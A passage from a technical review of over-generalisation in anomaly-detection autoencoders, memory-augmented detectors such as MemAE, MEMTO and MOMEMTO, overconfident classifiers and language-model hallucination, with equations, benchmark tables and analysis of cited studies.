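Here $\sigma$ is the factor by which the bottleneck shrinks the harmless variation it compresses most, and $\eta$ is the relative error the designer will tolerate. If the bottleneck shrinks a variation to a fiftieth of its size and the designer tolerates a 10% error, the decoder must amplify it by a factor of at least 45. Small disturbances in normal inputs can then cause large errors and false alarms. A smoother decoder avoids this but may over-generalise, rebuilding small defects along with harmless variation.

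The three explanations are compatible, and different networks may fail for different reasons. The linear proof is closest to the explanation from shared features, because it requires only that an anomaly follow the same pattern as normal data in the directions the model keeps. It does not require an identity mapping or a powerful decoder.

### How broad training could add blind spots

Let $U$ be the set of patterns that are normal for one machine, and $T$ the larger set that a model can reproduce. If the model returns the nearest pattern it can produce, the error for an input $s$ is its distance to $T$, and

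$$\text{dist}(s, T) \le \text{dist}(s, U) \quad \text{whenever } U \subseteq T$$

Adding a pattern to $T$ never increases the error for a given fault. Yamaç and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear models, which is that a model able to reproduce several groups of normal data must also reproduce every sum of their members. Suppose only the first sensor varies on one machine, giving readings such as (5,0), and only the second varies on another, giving readings such as (0,5). A linear model that reproduces readings from both machines must also reproduce (5,5), even if that reading indicates a fault on either one.

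Non-linear models can avoid reproducing anomalies. In a small test by Yamaç and colleagues, a linear network and a ReLU network both learned two groups of normal data, and the anomalies lay in the space spanned jointly by the two groups. The linear network had an AUC-ROC of 0.46, about as bad as guessing, while the ReLU network had a perfect 1.0. The ReLU network happened to learn a tight description of the two groups, but the reconstruction objective did not require it to. A linear network that encoded each input as a single number also did badly, because it reconstructed both normal data and anomalies poorly.

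*Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that image anomaly detectors designed for one class of object lose much of their performance when a single model must serve many classes. *Dinomaly* (2024) reports a common belief that diverse normal data push a network to generalise to unseen patterns, and *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) states this as fact. Neither paper tests the effect of diversity separately from the other difficulties of serving many classes. Adding random noise to the encoding is a common countermeasure, but *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) finds it of limited use on complex medical and industrial images.

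A time-series foundation model is trained on much more varied data. A slow rise that would mean a fault in the pump resembles many ordinary series in MOMENT's pretraining data. The size of MOMENT's encodings does not force it to discard detail either, because each encoding holds far more numbers than the patch it represents. Hiding patches during pretraining should discourage copying, since a model cannot copy what is missing from its input, but copying becomes possible when a detector supplies the whole window.

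### What MOMENT can reproduce

Yoon and colleagues tested the pretrained model MOMENT, without fine-tuning, on synthetic series including sine waves, seasonal cycles on a trend, step patterns, random walks and copies of similar patterns at other levels. MOMENT reproduced them accurately. The random walks are the most revealing because each step is random, so no learned pattern predicts the path. To reconstruct one accurately, MOMENT must carry detailed information about the readings through to its output. The evidence consists of example plots, with no error rates for each kind of series.

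In a noisy version of the level-shift test described earlier, the errors on normal sequences also rose, which made shifted and normal inputs even harder to tell apart. The threshold added to the difficulty because it was set by the largest training error, so a single badly reconstructed sample could raise it and hide more of the shifted sequences.

These tests show that MOMENT over-generalises to shifts in level, but they do not show that broad pretraining is the cause. The same network without pretraining would normalise each window in the same way, so it could also preserve a shifted level. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to repeat the level-shift test on the same network trained from scratch on one domain.

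Yoon and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained starting points on the TSB-AD-U benchmark, and pretraining helped. Without any memory, the model had an AUC-PR of 22.44% when it started from random weights and 29.58% when it started from MOMENT's pretrained weights. (29.58% is about 0.30 on the scale used earlier.) AUC-ROC rose by less, from 67.35% to 69.33%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that pretraining ruins detection, but it does not refute over-generalisation. A large network trained from scratch for two passes over limited data may reconstruct normal readings poorly, which causes false alarms. Pretraining could reduce these false alarms by more than it increases missed faults, which would raise the average score. Neither measure shows the relative size of these two effects.

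### Fine-tuning on many domains at once

If broader training enlarges the set of patterns that a model reproduces, fine-tuning it on many domains together might lower its scores. Yoon and colleagues divided the 350 evaluation series into 32 domains, such as medical series from one dataset or web-service series from another. They fine-tuned each foundation model separately on each domain, producing 32 models, and then fine-tuned a single model on all domains. TimesFM and Chronos are mainly forecasting models, while DADA is a pretrained anomaly detector. The table gives the results in percent.

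| Model | AUC-PR, separate | AUC-PR, joint | AUC-ROC, separate | AUC-ROC, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 30.22 | 29.58 | 70.04 | 69.33 |
| TimesFM | 32.79 | 26.67 | 70.70 | 66.95 |
| Chronos | 27.02 | 26.43 | 65.78 | 65.48 |
| DADA | 32.20 | 33.08 | 72.86 | 70.04 |

Joint fine-tuning lowered TimesFM's AUC-PR by about six points, and that of MOMENT and Chronos by less than one point each. DADA's AUC-PR rose by almost a point, but its AUC-ROC fell by nearly three. MOMEMTO, which has a memory, improved on both measures.

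The pattern is only weak evidence that breadth causes over-generalisation. The largest loss came from TimesFM, which predicts readings from earlier ones and so cannot copy its target from the input. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) adopts prediction to avoid near-identity copying. A forecaster can still over-generalise by predicting the continuation of a fault too well, but then one would expect a similar loss for Chronos. Capacity is another possible cause. For MOMENT, the 32 separate models have about 12.3 billion weights in total, compared with 0.385 billion for the joint model, so each domain has far fewer weights to itself in the joint model. Since all four models had already been pretrained on broad data, the comparison varies only the breadth of the much shorter second round of training.

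Other results suggest that fine-tuning matters little for MOMENT. Yoon and colleagues left out one domain at a time, fine-tuned MOMENT on the remaining 31 and tested it on the missing one. Its average AUC-PR was 29.68%, practically the same as when fine-tuning included every domain. Giving it a larger share of the training data also improved its scores little or not at all. Training on a machine's normal readings apparently did little to narrow what MOMENT could reproduce, so the limits on its reconstructions must come mostly from its pretraining and architecture.

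### Spikes, missed faults and stronger detectors

MOMENT does not reproduce every anomaly. It failed to rebuild a sharp one-point spike, which a true identity mapping would have copied. The faults it does reproduce tend to be smooth or to keep a familiar shape at a new level. Over-generalisation could therefore be a minor problem on a plant where most faults are brief spikes.

Results from other pretrained models also vary with the data. Shyalika, Bagga and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundational Models*, tested TimeGPT, a commercial foundation model, on several datasets without fine-tuning. On data from a paper mill, it found every anomaly with a precision of 0.91. On data from an experimental assembly line, its precision was similar at 0.84, but it found only 6% of the anomalies. If every anomaly is counted as unfamiliar, its over-generalisation rate, as defined earlier, was zero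 for the paper mill and at most 94% for the assembly line.

Shyalika and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on each dataset, and it performed more consistently than TimeGPT. The autoencoder's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 on the paper mill and 0.63 on the assembly line, while TimeGPT scored 0.95 and 0.11. The researchers conclude that older methods often match or beat foundation models at this task and that fine-tuning helps only marginally, though their study covers early models and few datasets.

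Some newer pretrained detectors do considerably better. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, DADA with separate fine-tuning had the second-highest AUC-ROC, behind only the jointly trained MOMEMTO, even though DADA lacks MOMEMTO's memory. Its AUC-PR was still lower than that of LSTM-AD, a forecasting network with no pretraining (32.20% against 33.64%). For images, Zhang and colleagues report leading results on four benchmarks with a pretrained encoder and no decoder. Their system compares encodings with stored normal examples, so the encoder's broad pretraining cannot help it reconstruct a defect.

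## Why classifiers and language models answer confidently on unfamiliar inputs

A reconstruction model over-generalises when it reproduces a fault too accurately. Classifiers and language models produce answers rather than copies, so their confident mistakes need a different explanation. Researchers have described four mechanisms, only some of which involve missing knowledge that a store of facts can supply.

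### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, the same formula that turns similarities into shares in a memory lookup. In both cases, only the differences between scores matter and the results sum to one. A classifier with no class for "none of these" must therefore divide the full 100% among the classes it has.

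*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers built from ReLU units give high-confidence predictions when an input is far enough from the training data. Dividing the probability evenly among the classes would be more useful, because it would warn that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is trained to label a pump "idle" at about 20 degrees and "running" at about 24, and its score for "running" exceeds its score for "idle" by $x - 22$, where $x$ is the temperature. Its confidence in "running" then keeps rising with the temperature, even far above the readings it was trained on.

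| Temperature | Score difference | Probability of "idle" | Probability of "running" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| 22 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 35 | 13 | 0.0002% | 99.9998% |

A reading of 35 degrees from a failing bearing belongs to neither class, yet the classifier is far more confident about it than about a typical running pump. This happens because the classifier's confidence depends on how far a reading is from the boundary at 22 degrees, regardless of how close it is to the training data.

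The general proof relies on the linear behaviour of ReLU networks far from the data, described earlier. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and it eventually stays in one region where the network is linear. In that region the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. Let $m$ be the class whose score rises fastest. Its probability is

$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{\alpha (v_k - v_m)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_m}}$$

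Each $(v_k - v_m)\cdot x$ is negative, so the sum shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches one. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which is a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not change the limit.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, but the pixels of an image have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on images. They took a network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles and scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of about 8. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network still had over 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

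Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The network's average confidence was 0.95 on new pictures of its own ten classes and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Extra training on noise, with a penalty for confidence, cut that share to 12%. For photographs of other everyday objects and animals, which look more like the training data, the share accepted stayed at about 71%.

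One kind of classifier avoids this problem by computing each score as a sum of terms that shrink with distance from stored training points. Far from the data, every score approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues also prove this, but they had no equivalent guarantee for ordinary deep networks.

A language model also uses softmax to choose each next word, but it can write "I don't know." The requirement that probabilities sum to one therefore cannot explain why it fails to abstain.

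### Drift towards a default answer

Unfamiliar inputs do not always raise confidence. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a fixed default, according to Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The default is close to the best single answer for someone who knows the training labels $y_i$ but cannot see the input:

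$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. For an ordinary classifier, the default is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the default is 10% for each, which clearly indicates uncertainty. But if 990 of 1,000 training windows from a pump are labelled "normal", the default is "normal" with 99% confidence, so drift produces over-generalisation.

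Kang and colleagues looked for the drift on eight datasets, with different network designs and loss functions, and found it in most of their tests. In their explanation, training fits each layer's weights to the patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, and the constants that each layer adds increasingly dominate the output.

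This is compatible with the theorem about growing confidence, which concerns inputs scaled up by a very large factor. The drift can also be incomplete. In the experiment with house numbers, confidence fell from 0.95 to only 0.80, while the default for ten equally common classes would be 0.10.

Some inputs moved a model's outputs away from the default instead of toward it. Images deliberately altered to fool a classifier had this effect, as did speckled noise on photographs of faces. A network that estimates age predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. The evidence is thinner for text than for images. It comes from one set of product reviews, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, which may have exaggerated the drift.

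Designers can choose a network's default behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by choosing what it predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. A random guess among ten classes scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the default favours abstention. As they added noise to the images, this network abstained more often, while a standard classifier on the same task never abstained.

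Language models also have defaults, and fine-tuning can set them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. Then they fine-tuned three copies:

- The first copy trained on the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it gave more and more wrong answers.
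- The second trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest. It abstained more as test questions became less familiar.
- The third trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions. Its rate of abstention did not vary with familiarity.

The third copy is the important control because it shows that examples of abstention must be paired with questions the model could not already answer. Fine-tuning on correct answers to such questions teaches the model to produce something that looks like an answer even when it has no basis for one.

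Rewards had a similar effect. On four-option questions, one version of the model received 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess then earned −1.75 on average, which was better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0 instead, the model abstained on them. These experiments used one small, old model and short questions in the same style as the fine-tuning data. They show that training can set a model's default response to unfamiliar questions, but not which default the developers of current models have set.

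### Common facts that displace rare ones

A language model can also give a wrong answer when the right one was in its training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of these errors to competition between facts that share most of their wording. "Happy New" usually continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". If the first phrase is much more common in training, the model may respond mainly to "Happy" and complete the second phrase with "Year".

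To measure this, they trained models from scratch on artificial phrases in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. The relative hallucination rate $R$ is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common prompt. If $P$ is the number of common examples per rare one, they found

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

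where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2 common examples per rare one to 10 therefore adds as much to $R$ as going from 10 to 50. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the prompt relative to its distinctive part, and with the size of the model. Curves fitted on the artificial data predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

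Some published models made similar errors. A Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". These are single examples from older models, so they are weak evidence of how often the error occurs.

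Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds no facts. It hides words in the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without them. If hiding "African" barely changes the prediction, the word had too little influence, and the method subtracts the prediction made without it:

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the word})$$

On one of the paper's tests, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The information needed for the extra correct answers must already have been in the model's weights or in the prompt, so a lack of knowledge did not cause the original errors.

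The logarithmic law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and a rate cannot exceed 100%. The researchers also could not measure how common each fact is in real training text, or examine the training data of leading commercial models. The effect of model size is particularly uncertain. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise more strongly from common patterns, but Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found the reverse in a toy experiment. Their smallest network, with about 1,500 weights, solved four sums withheld from training, while larger networks memorised the training sums and failed on all four. The larger networks were also much better at memorising capital cities. Neither experiment resembles the training of a current frontier model closely enough to settle the question.

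### Training and tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some errors likely and that later training can preserve them.

Their argument about pretraining concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be entirely new. Many facts seen once therefore imply many more that the model has never seen. For a large training set and questions with many possible wrong answers, the bound is roughly

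$$\text{error rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to texts and how often such texts occur. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because it trains the model to imitate the training text. A model can avoid the errors by abstaining far more often than abstentions appear in that text, but it then imitates the text less well. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models and does not make hallucination inevitable after further training.

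*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, does not define truth separately from the source of the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacked, so successful generalisation would count as failure. The 2025 version avoids this problem by allowing any set of statements to count as errors.

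After pretraining, developers fine-tune models and compare them on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On those nine, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

Suppose a test gives one point for each correct answer, and a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40, and an average of 64 if it guesses, with 36 wrong answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would lower the average score with guessing to 28 and leave the score with abstaining at 60.

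They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$, so a model gains by answering only when it is confident enough. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points.

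This argument is about the best strategy in a test, and does not measure how strongly developers train their models towards benchmark scores or how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. The reward experiment on Llama 2 provides part of the missing evidence, because changing the reward for abstention changed whether the model guessed.

Better incentives may not be enough, because a model also needs a good estimate of $p$. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used an equivalent scoring rule to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, by reinforcement learning. The changes they tried brought no consistent gains. They had more success with a separate selector, which learned from 8,000 marked answers to judge whether an answer was correct. On trivia questions, the system with the selector answered 31% of the questions and got 14.5%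 of those wrong, compared with 20% answered and 23% of those wrong for a simpler confidence filter. On a second set of questions, which the selector had not trained on, the system scored worse than one that always abstained.

### How often models answer wrongly in 2026

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small commercial models on PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises little-known facts. Every question had a correct answer, and the models had no documents to consult. When a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess to see whether abstaining had prevented an error. Both rates below include these guesses. The over-generalisation rate is the share of wrong answers that the model gave instead of abstaining, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it withheld by abstaining.

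| Model and instruction | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Over-generalisation rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97% | 53% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 12% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, told the points for each outcome | 56% | 36% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 99.9% | 44% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
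| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 53% | 16% |

With no special instruction, both models answered almost everything and were wrong about half the time. One added instruction cut GPT-5 mini's over-generalisation rate from 95% to 12%, but also made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. The prompt in the third row adds a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a request for a confidence estimate, and some general principles about honesty. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstention had the largest effect of the three. None of these instructions gave the model new facts, so its default behaviour reflects a strong tendency to answer as well as gaps in its knowledge.

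Frontier models have far more knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On a later leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and GPT-6 Astra scored 44. In the firm's most recent figures, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 67.

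Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of questions. Given that accuracy and its index score, it must have been wrong on about 24%, which leaves 9% for abstentions and any partly correct answers. Fable 5.2 was right on 79% and wrong on about 12%, which also leaves 9%. If both Claude models were asked the same questions, nearly all the improvement came from right answers replacing wrong ones, with little change in how often the model abstained. When Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

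AA-Omniscience also has a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Like the over-generalisation rate, it would be zero for a model that always abstained. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, at 1%.

Developers' own hallucination rates come from other tests and can be much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later that day. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. These rates cannot be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, whose questions are deliberately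 difficult.

### What a store of facts could repair

A store is best suited to facts that the model never saw in training or saw only once. If the system finds a document with a person's correct birthday, the model no longer has to guess it. Retrieval does help most with such rare facts.

Retrieval may also help when a common fact displaces a rare one, because a retrieved passage can repeat the distinctive detail that the model neglected, but only if the model follows the passage. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on questions supplied with text that conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and it gave the answer in the text only 8.5% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a fact in the input still may not override one in the weights.

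Defaults and incentives are harder to correct with retrieval, because the model reverts to its trained behaviour when a search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring applies equally to models with retrieval, since a guess still scores higher than an abstention whenever the search fails. A store of facts also doesn't give a classifier a "none of these" option, though a store of examples could do so indirectly if the system measured how far an input was from them.

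Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The database determines how many questions the system can answer, but the "I don't know" rule prevents false answers. Suppose a model cannot answer 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 95 of them. Adding a database that supplies 80 of the missing answers could cut the errors from 95 to 19. The model would still get 95% of the remaining 20 questions wrong, so its over-generalisation rate would not have changed.

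## Memories that limit what a model can reconstruct

A reconstruction-based detector already reproduces too much, so its memory limits what it can reconstruct, whereas a store of facts gives a language model more information to use. Gong and colleagues proposed this kind of limiting memory in 2019 in MemAE (memory-augmented autoencoder), which papers on later designs cite as the origin of their approach.

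An ordinary autoencoder passes its encoding of an input straight to the decoder. MemAE instead uses the encoding to look up stored items and passes the decoder a blend of them. Since the items are learned from normal data, the blend should represent something normal whatever the input was. For example, when a MemAE trained on handwritten 5s was given a 9, it reconstructed a 5 of similar shape, so the reconstruction error was large.

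### From an encoding to a blend

MemAE compares the encoding $z$ with each stored item $m_i$ by cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

$$d(z, m_i) = \frac{z \cdot m_i}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert m_i \rVert}$$

The similarity $d(z, m_i)$ is 1 if $z$ and $m_i$ point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The softmax formula from the first section, without a temperature, then turns the similarities of all $N$ items into weights, $w_i = e^{d(z, m_i)} / \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{d(z, m_j)}$.

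Next comes hard shrinkage, which removes every item whose weight does not exceed a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\hat{w}_i = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } w_i > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MemAE divides the surviving weights by their total, so that they sum to one again, and gives the decoder the blend $\hat{z} = \sum_i \hat{w}_i m_i$. Here is an invented case with four items and a threshold of 0.25:

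| Item | Cosine similarity | Softmax weight | After shrinkage | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| C | −0.48 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.88 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax alone could not have produced such a selective blend. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the largest weight is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. With the 2,000 memory items that Gong and colleagues used for video, a perfect match could receive at most 0.4% of the blend before shrinkage. They recommend a shrinkage threshold between $1/N$ and $3/N$, where $N$ is the number of items.

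The sudden jump at the threshold is awkward for training, which needs gradients, so in practice they use a continuous version with a tiny constant $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\max(w_i - \lambda,\, 0)\; w_i}{|w_i - \lambda| + \epsilon}$$

Training also penalises the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{w}_i \log \hat{w}_i$$

In the example with four items, shrinkage and rescaling lower the entropy from 1.16 to 0.66. The full training objective is the reconstruction error plus $0.0002\,E$, averaged over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the items along with the rest of the network, but on each input it changes only the items used in the blend. After training, the items stay fixed.

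### Why many small weights let anomalies through

A blend of memory items whose weights are non-negative and sum to one always lies within the region that has the items as its corners. For example, if encodings consist of two numbers and the memory holds (1,1), (7,1) and (1,7), an anomaly with the encoding (3,3) lies in the middle of the triangle formed by those items.

| Items allowed in the blend | Closest possible blend | Distance from the anomaly |
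|---|---|---|
| Three | (3,3) | 0 |
| Two | (4,4) | 1.41 |
| One | (1,1) | 2.83 |

With all three items, the memory can return the anomaly's own encoding, and the decoder can then reproduce the fault. Limiting the number of items forces the blend to differ from that encoding. MemAE computes its weights from similarities rather than searching for the closest blend, so it will not always produce an exact match, but dense weights make one possible.

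Sparse weights only partly prevent the model from reconstructing anomalies. It would still reconstruct an anomaly at (4,4) by combining two normal items. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2023) note in *Diversity-Measurable Anomaly Detection* that a combination of normal items can form an abnormal encoding.

The method also assumes that each item represents something normal. Training does not directly ensure this, because an item only has to help rebuild normal data, and items that store only pen strokes could do that too. Gong and colleagues examined this by decoding single items from a model trained on 9s. The results were blurry and noisy but recognisable as 9s.

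### MemAE's results

Gong and colleagues compared the AUC-ROC scores of MemAE, the same autoencoder without a memory, and a version with a memory but neither shrinkage nor the entropy penalty.

| Test | No memory | Dense weights | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| UCSD-Ped2, video of a walkway | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
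| ShanghaiTech, video of 13 scenes | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

The gains were consistent but small, and on ShanghaiTech the dense memory did worse than no memory. Part of the benefit may come from sparsity in general. On UCSD-Ped2, an autoencoder with no memory but a penalty for large encodings also reached 0.929, about halfway between the plain autoencoder and MemAE.

In the two image tests, only one class of pictures counted as normal. Li and colleagues ran the harder nine-digit test described earlier. The plain autoencoder averaged 0.63 and MemAE 0.73. Their design, which passes each encoding through eight small memories in turn, averaged 0.87. A carefully tuned variational autoencoder without a memory nearly matched this, at 0.85.

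The memory models also failed on the digit 1, which the plain autoencoder had reproduced so well. MemAE scored 0.17 and the eight-memory design 0.42, both worse than guessing, so the memories still didn't limit reconstruction enough to exclude a very simple shape.

### Gated updates in MEMTO

Xiao, Shao and Wang (2021) applied the idea to sensor data in *Memory-augmented Adversarial Autoencoders for Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They replaced the similarity search with a learned layer that turns each encoding directly into weights. The decoder still received only a weighted blend of stored items.

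Song, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MEMTO*, changed how the items themselves learn. Their model handles windows of 100 time points from many sensors and gives each time point its own encoding. The memory has just ten items. For each item $m_i$, the model averages the encodings in the window, giving more weight to those that resemble the item. Call this average $c_i$. A gate $\psi$ then decides how much of it to absorb:

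$$\psi = \sigma(U m_i + W c_i), \qquad m_i \leftarrow (1-\psi) \circ m_i + \psi \circ c_i$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry of the item is 2, the corresponding entry of the average is 3, and the gate is 0.1, the new value is 2.1. Training adjusts the matrices $U$ and $W$, so the model learns how much each entry should change. The updates stop when training ends.

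Memory items that start with poor values can keep them if training changes the items only in small steps, and Song and colleagues found that random starting values made training unstable. They therefore train the model in two phases. In the first, it learns to reconstruct its inputs. They then encode a random tenth of the training data, group the encodings into ten clusters with K-means, and use the cluster centres as the initial memory items for the second phase.

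To test the effect, they put three kinds of memory into the same network: MemAE's, their own, and that of an earlier video model called MNAD, which adds new encodings to its memory items without a gate. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, on five datasets.

| Memory | Random start | K-means start |
|---|---|---|
| MemAE's | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| MNAD's | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| MEMTO's, with the gate | 87.3 | 95.7 |

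The starting values mattered more than the gate. From a random start, the gate added about eight points, but when K-means set the starting values, all three memories scored within two points of each other. The effect of the starting values also varied by dataset. On data from a NASA satellite, MEMTO scored 70.1 from a random start and 96.6 from K-means. The second phase lengthened training from 50 to 122 seconds on one dataset.

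These scores come from a lenient rule that credits a detector with an entire anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it. When Yoon and colleagues ran MEMTO on the TSB-AD-U benchmark, which doesn't use this rule, its AUC-ROC averaged 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Limiting reconstruction may not be what helped MEMTO in its own tests. Its anomaly score multiplies the reconstruction error by a weight that grows with the distance from an encoding to the nearest memory item. Without that weight, the average F1 fell from 95.7 to 69.2, while the same network with no memory scored 69.5. The memory had not made reconstruction error a better warning signal. Distance alone scored 60.2, so the gain came from combining the two. The F1 calculation may have inflated that gain, because the weight concentrates the anomaly score on a few time points and a single flagged point is enough for an anomaly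 to count as detected. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not inspect what the ten memory items had stored.

### MOMEMTO, stage by stage

Yoon and colleagues released MOMEMTO in September 2025 and revised it in 2026. They point out that MEMTO needs a separate model for each domain, and that each model must train its encoder before it can fill its memory. MOMENT's encoder is already pretrained, so it can supply good starting values for the memory immediately.

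MOMEMTO keeps MOMENT's patch encodings, 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers each for a full window, as $q$ for the decoder. For the lookup, it makes a copy, $q'$, and scales each vector in it to unit length.

Each memory item in MEMTO represents a single moment, whereas each item in MOMEMTO has the layout of a whole encoded window, with 64 positions in order and 65,536 numbers in all. For a shorter window, MOMEMTO uses only the positions that contain data.

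**Initialisation.** The memory starts with one item for each of the benchmark's 32 domains. Each item is the average encoding of $S_i$ windows, drawn at random from a tenth of that domain's training data:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{S_i} \sum_{s=1}^{S_i} q_s$$

This needs no clustering or extra training phase. But an average can be a poor prototype. If half of a domain's windows begin at a peak and half at a trough, their average may resemble neither.

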